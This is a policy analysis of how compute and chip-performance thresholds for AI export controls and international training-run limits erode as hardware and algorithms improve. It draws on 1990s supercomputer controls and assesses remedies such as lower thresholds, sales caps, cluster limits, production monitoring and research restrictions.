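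Even the forecasts of what would be on sale were unreliable. In December 2001 the president's report named ten companies that would supposedly sell 32-processor computers early the next year. GAO contacted them and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. Other companies said there was no software or demand for it. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply, because the industry had made its case informally. GAO added that countries of concern had found it difficult to build computers in this range and could now buy them.

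The limit lagged behind the market in the early 1990s, when supercomputer rules covered makers of ordinary workstations, but it was too high in 2002, when the government acted on an industry forecast that turned out to be wrong. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also found the January 2001 increase poorly justified, although the president's report acknowledged clustering by then.

### Does the comparison with AI chips hold?

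The mass-market problem also applies to AI chips. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton to lift the controls because her company's workstations now exceeded the threshold. The RTX 4090 gaming card similarly passed 4,800 TPP in 2022. By Goodman and colleagues' criteria, gaming cards are about as hard to control as a product can be, because they are small and cheap, and shops sell tens of millions of them a year.

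Companies in 1995 doubted that they could track more than a few thousand machines, but Epoch AI can now trace most of the world's millions of frontier AI chips to a known owner. Large numbers are therefore a weaker argument against control than they were in the 1990s, as long as the chips stay concentrated in a few companies' data centers.

Production is also concentrated today, as parts of the computer industry were in 1995. Nearly all the microprocessors in fast computers then came from American companies or their licensees. This gave the government little control, because the same processors went into ordinary workstations worldwide. Having few factories therefore helps a regulator only if those factories must also report the weaker products they make.

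The largest difference is the amount of computing needed. In 1995 the first group of military tasks above the lower bound needed less than twice the performance of one uncontrollable machine. The assumed AI training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs at least 160,000 chips, each a quarter as fast as an H100, running for a year. A research group could build the clusters of 2000, but few organizations could assemble 160,000 chips unnoticed. The experience of 2000 is therefore a poor guide to an agreement with a high limit on training runs. It is a close guide to one that bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, because a few hundred such chips could reach that limit in a year.

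Goodman and colleagues could ask which single machine a task required, because many of their tasks could not be split well across machines. AI training can be split across chips, though with some loss, so a run does not require any particular chip speed. The upper bound for AI chips therefore has to be a number of chips at a given speed instead of a TPP.

The lower bound still works for single chips, but using it alone would eventually put the H100 below the threshold. Suppose officials kept raising the threshold to match the best gaming card, as the US government did with mass-market computers. The H100 has about three times the TPP of the RTX 4090. If the best card improved by 32% a year, as it did from 2018 to 2022, the threshold would pass the H100 about four years after the RTX 4090 appeared. At 11% a year, the rate from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, this would take about eleven years.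 Either way, millions of H100s would become excluded chips, whether or not anyone had checked what they could be used for.

Under export controls, American companies could always sell faster computers at home, and the home market kept raising the performance of ordinary machines. The companies could also argue that foreign rivals would take any sales they lost. Under an international agreement, every producing country could apply the threshold to its own buyers as well. Ordinary products that exceeded it would then be subject to the agreement's duties, and no rival could legally supply them without those duties.

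An export threshold depends on all the producers continuing to apply it. The arrangement between the United States and Japan was under strain by 1990, when several European companies seemed ready to enter the market without being bound by it. In January 2002 the United States raised its limit without the consent of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls. State Department officials warned that this could make it harder to reach agreement on other exports later. Applying an AI chip threshold at home would also burden a government's own citizens and companies, so the pressure to raise it could be stronger than it was in the 1990s.

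## Ways to keep a threshold effective as chips change

The compute available for a run is the surviving stock of chips multiplied by the share that can be gathered, the pooling efficiency, the yearly FLOP per H100-equivalent and the length of the run. Crossover occurs when this product reaches the compute the run needs. Each remedy changes one or two of these terms. Most affect the stock, which responds slowly because chips already sold keep working for years.

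### Lowering the threshold

A lower threshold reduces T, the speed of each new excluded chip, while a limit on sales or production reduces n, the number shipped each year. The stock stops growing at nT/d, so halving either n or T halves its final size. In the example, the stock would level off at 625,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1.25 million.

With pooling efficiency at 0.3, an actor who held every excluded chip could start the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP after 14 months instead of seven. An actor with 10% of the chips would still never have enough compute for that run. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, this actor would have enough after 1.8 years instead of 1.4.

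Halving the threshold makes the actor gather about twice as many chips as halving shipments does. Once the stock has leveled off, the run needs 21% of it in either case, which is 1.06 million of 5 million chips if the threshold is halved and about 530,000 of 2.5 million if shipments are halved. A larger cluster needs more buildings and cables, and it fails more often. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a cluster of 530,000 chips would be interrupted about every six minutes, and one of 1.06 million about every three.

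Slower chips may also work together less efficiently, depending on what their makers cut. If they cut only arithmetic speed, as Nvidia did with the H20, each unit of speed comes with twice the memory and link bandwidth, and the chips may spend less time waiting for data. If they cut memory and links too, developers must split the model into more pieces, which can lower efficiency. A drop in efficiency from 0.3 to 0.25 would raise the share the actor needs from 21% to about 26%.

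Buyers can offset a halved threshold by buying twice as many slower chips, which doubles n and leaves nT unchanged. A limit on shipments prevents this as long as the threshold stays fixed. A lower threshold also covers more ordinary products. Lowering it from 4,800 TPP to 2,400 would cover the RTX 4080 and the older RTX 3090 Ti, and their owners would have to register them.

With a schedule of reductions fixed in advance, the threshold keeps falling unless the parties decide to stop it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead requires a decision to lower the threshold. The head of the treaty's technical body can change the run limits and the cluster limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto, so a reduction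 made this way lasts only 30 days if either country opposes it.

The EU AI Act, already in force, has a similar weakness. It puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari notes that the Act allows updates to this number but contains no formula for making them. The revision he cites would raise it to 10^26. US supercomputer limits also rose at every revision from 1991 to 2002.

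To keep up with a threefold yearly fall in compute needs, a threshold of 4,800 would have to drop to 1,600 after one year and about 180 after three, roughly the level of a 2014 gaming card. Even that would not be enough if it applied only to new chips. In the example, lowering the threshold on this schedule from the first year delays the actor with 10% of the stock from 1.4 years to just under two, because the faster chips sold in the early months are still running. Retirements remove less than a fifth of the stock each year, so once a stock exists, even ending all sales can't keep pace with a need that falls more than about 1.2-fold a year.

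### Chips bought before the change

When the parties lower a threshold, some exempt chips that people already bought lawfully end up above it. The parties can keep exempting those chips or bring them under the agreement, and for the first few years this choice matters more than how far they lower the threshold.

Suppose the parties act after five years, when the example's stock is 790,000 H100-equivalents. All of these chips are above the halved threshold. The table gives the unmonitored stock in thousands of H100-equivalents.

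| Change made in year 5 | At once | After 1 more year | After 5 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 790 | 873 | 1,081 |
| Shipments halved | 790 | 760 | 686 |
| Threshold halved for new chips only | 790 | 760 | 686 |
| Threshold halved, owners register half the old chips | 395 | 437 | 540 |
| Threshold halved, owners register all the old chips | 0 | 113 | 395 |

If the old chips keep their exemption, lowering the threshold does no more than limiting shipments. Half of the exempt stock is still working three and a half years later. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that entered China before the United States tightened its rules in 2023 (Phillips-Robins and Tan, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, 2026).

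An exemption also gives buyers a reason to buy early. If they double their purchases in the year before the cut, they add a million chips, or 250,000 H100-equivalents. The halved threshold keeps out only 125,000 H100-equivalents a year, so offsetting the extra purchases takes two years. Governments could do the same on a larger scale, and Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand.

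Scher and colleagues' draft does not exempt existing chips. It gives each country 120 days to find its existing clusters above the limit and move them into declared facilities, and forbids owners to split up a cluster to avoid this. Broken and surplus chips still count as working chips until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed, so the rules cover hardware that owners retire but keep. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. This is their answer to people who think old chips aren't worth tracking down because new production will soon dwarf the old stock.

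Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could acquire chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes. The Constitution requires the government to compensate the owners. In the example, the stock after five years is about 3.2 million chips, and buying them all would cost $27 billion at $8,500 each, the approximate price of a Siyuan 590 in 2025. Monitoring the chips where they are would be cheaper, but it requires finding them first. That is feasible for H20s in a few companies' data centers. Nobody registered gaming cards at sale, so the bottom row of the table can't be achieved for them.

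### Indexing the threshold to the best chip

The parties could instead let the threshold rise with the technology, at a fixed fraction k of the best chip's score:

T(t) = k × B(t)

This keeps the number of covered products manageable and stops ordinary computers from gradually coming under the agreement. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration plans to sell China chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. If speed doubles every 1.43 years, a chip that old is about half as fast as the best one, so k is roughly 0.5.

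Indexing the threshold to chip speed keeps the gap between excluded and covered chips constant, but it lets excluded chips get faster without limit. Faster chips do not increase the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose the example's threshold rises by 62.3% a year, the growth rate of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, and makers still ship a million excluded chips a year. The stock of excluded chips then reaches 4 million H100-equivalents after five years and 46 million after ten, compared with 0.79 million and 1.08 million under a fixed threshold. The actor with 10% of these chips could never complete the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP under the fixed threshold, but has enough compute for it after about three years under the indexed one.

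These figures don't include chips that were covered until the threshold rose past them. Indexing the threshold upward is defensible if the aim is to keep a lead, since the largest training runs have grown even faster than chips. But it defeats an agreement meant to keep a particular ability out of reach.

### Indexing it to a state's own production

A second kind of index follows the chips a restricted country can make itself. In August 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) released a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, to the Commerce Secretary. Moolenaar proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would let American companies sell China chips at most marginally better than the best chip it produces at a commercially relevant scale. An annual intelligence assessment would set the level using TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth.

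He argues that denying China a chip it can already make achieves little and gives up a market, while tying the limit to the American frontier lets Chinese developers benefit from American progress. Phillips-Robins and Tan agree, and note that Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei expects its own to improve.

In April 2026, Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. It caps the limit at 110% of the performance of the best Chinese chip, and a chip counts only if its makers produce enough to meet a quarter of demand. This excludes prototypes, which a country could otherwise build just to raise its limit. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. If the 910C counts, the limit could be as high as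 about 13,200 TPP, which is below the H200 but almost three times the 4,800 TPP that the United States chose in 2022.

It is hard to establish whether the 910C counts. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. If, for illustration, Chinese demand were 2 million chips a year and Huawei made only one model, that model would equal 10% of demand under the first estimate and 40% under the second. Under the bill, a chip at 10% does not count, and if no chip counts, the government must refuse every sale. The bill could therefore set a limit of 13,200 TPP or block all exports, depending on the estimate of Huawei's output.

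One overestimate could also raise the limit permanently, because the bill forbids the government to set the limit below the previous year's unless it certifies a specific security threat. Phillips-Robins and Tan similarly note that a wrong yearly estimate affects a full year of orders, and that the chips remain in use after the estimate is corrected.

This index works better for export controls than for an international agreement. A country under the agreement could raise its own threshold by building better chips, and the threshold would still rise over time, though more slowly than if it were indexed to the frontier.

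### Adding memory and bandwidth limits

An agreement can cover any chip that exceeds a limit on memory capacity, memory bandwidth or link speed, whatever its TPP. Such limits reduce pooling efficiency and the useful FLOP per H100-equivalent, both of which would otherwise rise under a fixed threshold. The limits work only if exceeding any one of them is enough for a chip to be covered. The 2022 US rule covered only chips that exceeded two limits at once, and Nvidia escaped it by reducing link speed alone.

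Developers can still train a large model under a cap on memory per chip. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 16 terabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. Even with only 24 gigabytes each, the 530,000 chips in the assumed run would hold almost 13,000 terabytes. But one copy of the model would need at least 667 of these chips, compared with 200 chips that have 80 gigabytes each, and the extra traffic between chips slows training. A cap on memory bandwidth does more to limit inference and the inference-heavy part of reinforcement learning.

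Memory limits burden people who want memory for other purposes, such as video editing or running small models at home. Chip designers will also look for another attribute that the rules don't measure, so the list of limits needs revision too. Under the SCALE Act, the government could not change its metrics until two years after the first assessment, whereas Nvidia had the H800 on the market about five months after the 2022 rule.

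### Capping sales to a country

A cap on yearly sales limits n directly, and a cap on total holdings limits the stock itself. Either should be set in units of computing power. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) made this point in June 2025 about a reported cap of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the United Arab Emirates, which would allow more computing power with every chip generation. Measured by TPP, 500,000 Rubin GPUs are equivalent to 4.4 million H100s. A cap on the number of chips reliably limits computing power only when a frozen threshold also limits the speed of each chip.

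The United States adopted a sales cap in January 2026, when it made it possible to export Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. For each product, the Bureau of Industry and Security limits the total TPP shipped to China and Macau to half the total shipped to American customers since the product's launch. The cap is cumulative, so it stops growing when Americans stop buying the chip.

Estimates of its size differ. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), starts with 2 million H200s sold, assigns 85% of them to American buyers and arrives at 850,000 for China, or about 890,000 H200-equivalents with AMD's chip included. The total could reach 2.3 million if the government also approved H100s and other eligible products. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), counts all 2 million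 H200s as American purchases and gets about a million for China, with perhaps another million H100s. With 850,000 H200s running at 40% of peak speed, China could do about 21 runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

McGuire calculates that a million H200s would increase the AI compute China installs in 2026 by 250%, compared with using only its own chips. CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s that year, though it built this figure from two estimates that differ widely.

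Both also doubt that anyone can enforce the conditions. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity. CNAS points out that the memory maker SK Hynix had already sold all its high-bandwidth memory through 2026, and that TSMC's chief executive said demand for its most advanced production was about three times capacity. Exporters must also describe how Chinese buyers will keep military users out, but chips can change hands once they arrive. Huawei probably used another company as a front to obtain nearly 3 million chips from TSMC. McGuire concludes that the rule would block most or all sales if officials applied it faithfully and protect little if they applied it loosely.

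The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that the conditions keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and protect the supply of chips to American customers. In the bureau's press release, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that H200 sales will strengthen the American technology ecosystem, the bureau's wider goal. Officials can still refuse any application.

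CNAS concedes that if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports stay fixed, the American lead will widen, which reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. The larger worry is that the government will apply the same formula to newer chips. McGuire estimates that half of American purchases of the GB300, from Nvidia's next generation, would be 2.5 million chips, enough to increase the AI compute China installs each year by more than 1,000%.

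The American lead does not matter for an agreement that forbids training runs of a given size. A cap set at half of American chip purchases rises as those purchases grow, and a single year's allowance can far exceed the computing power required for a forbidden run.

### Capping total holdings

Moolenaar's letter also proposed capping China's total computing power, from imports and domestic production together, at 10% of America's, to prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". The SCALE Act lowers the cap to 5% and counts chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad. Existing controls had a gap abroad, because the administration did not block sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China until June 2026, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Moolenaar* (2026).

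The 5% cap might end exports immediately. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the US currently has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China, so China already has 8% to 11% of the American total. They would aim for a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, which would allow some sales.

A percentage cap also rises when American computing power does. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States has about 14 million H100-equivalents, so a 5% cap is about 700,000, enough for 18 runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If American capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, the cap rises to about 1.8 million. To rule out such a run by numbers alone, a cap would have to be fixed at less than about 53,000 H100-equivalents, assuming one actor gathered all the chips allowed and pooled them at 75% efficiency.

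The letter and the bill also rely on US export controls, which can't stop Huawei from producing chips. If Chinese production alone exceeds the cap, even a complete halt to exports would not keep China under it. An agreement could avoid this problem by requiring parties to limit their own factories' production and declare the chips they hold. The declaration would need to include excluded chips.

### Limiting clusters regardless of the chip

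Scher and colleagues avoid most of the problems with thresholds for individual chips by limiting the size of a cluster instead. Their rule would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents of AI chips together outside a monitored facility, however slow each chip is. A second limit caps the cluster's memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task.

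This changes the gatherable share and pooling efficiency but not the stock. About 53 chips, each at a threshold of 4,800 TPP, reach the speed limit. The memory test covers improvements that TPP doesn't measure. For example, an owner could have 16 H200s under the speed limit but only nine under the memory limit. The memory limit also prevents a single cluster from training a model of more than about 80 billion parameters, at 16 bytes each, unless it moves data elsewhere.

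An organizer then has to spread a run over many small sites. At a pooling efficiency of 0.3, the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take more than 8,000 clusters of the maximum size for a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed threshold for a ban and also the limit in this draft, would take only 17. Such a group of clusters would break the rule because its chips work together. But volunteers in the Pluralis experiment had a median connection about 35 times slower than 25 gigabits per second, so link speed alone would not reveal such a group.

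Barnett suggests that a memory limit may be enough to address training across many sites. If it isn't, governments could lower the cluster limit, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. Lowering the cluster limit would mean inspecting more owners, including smaller ones, and a competent organizer could disguise the traffic.

The cluster limit also has to shrink as methods improve. Scher and colleagues calculate that, at historical rates of progress, the smallest cluster that needs monitoring shrinks by a factor of three each year. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to one H100 after two and a half years and to one RTX 4090 a year later. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

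### Controlling chip production

Limits at the factory reduce n before chips are dispersed, and Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. A commentary on a draft treaty, published on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, recommends monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory and processors, as well as packaging, testing and server assembly. It also recommends restricting chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Chips are useful for a few years, but a factory keeps producing new ones, so a country could join the treaty, build up its industry and then withdraw.

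US legislators are pursuing equipment controls for different reasons. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to limit China's access to the machines and parts it needs to make advanced chips.

Production monitoring usually starts from the features of covered chips. The commentary on the treaty notes that inspectors could recognize today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialized matrix-multiplication circuits. Gaming cards have these circuits but use cheaper memory, so a count based on high-bandwidth memory would miss them. An agreement would have to extend reporting to these cards, covering at least their total TPP.

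Reporting alone doesn't reduce shipments, and an effective quota would be severe. Keeping the example's stock permanently too small, even if one actor held all of it, would limit makers to about 106,000 excluded chips a year at a pooling efficiency of 0.3. They shipped 44 million desktop graphics cards in 2025. A quota on data-center products is more realistic because one actor can gather those chips most easily.

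If monitoring fails, the commentary's fallback is to ban all new AI chips. This would sacrifice the benefits of permitted uses, and inspectors would still have to check that factories make only other products. Those products could include chips the ban doesn't cover, and factories with idle capacity would have a strong incentive to make more of them. Ansari adds that production may not stay so concentrated, and that chips able to report their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread.

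### Restricting research

None of the remedies so far slows the fall in the compute needed, the right-hand side of the condition. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes training more efficient, and Barnett thinks some such restriction is necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months. In the example, slowing efficiency gains from threefold to 1.2-fold a year delays an actor with 1% of the chips by about ten years. No hardware remedy comes close to that delay at a realistic cost. Restricting research into distributed training would also slow the rise in pooling efficiency.

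The draft treaty bans some research and lists approved training methods. Anyone who trains a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP has to show inspectors the code and data beforehand and may use only techniques on the list. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

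They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they want to exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Such exemptions are hard to define because a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one. The inspections do not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, where a good deal of useful research can take place.

Restrictions can fail suddenly, because another invention like the transformer could arrive with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, or work in military programs that inspectors can't enter. Barnett expects interviews and tracking to become much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. Restrictions also can't reverse past progress,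 so anyone with enough excluded chips can still use published methods.
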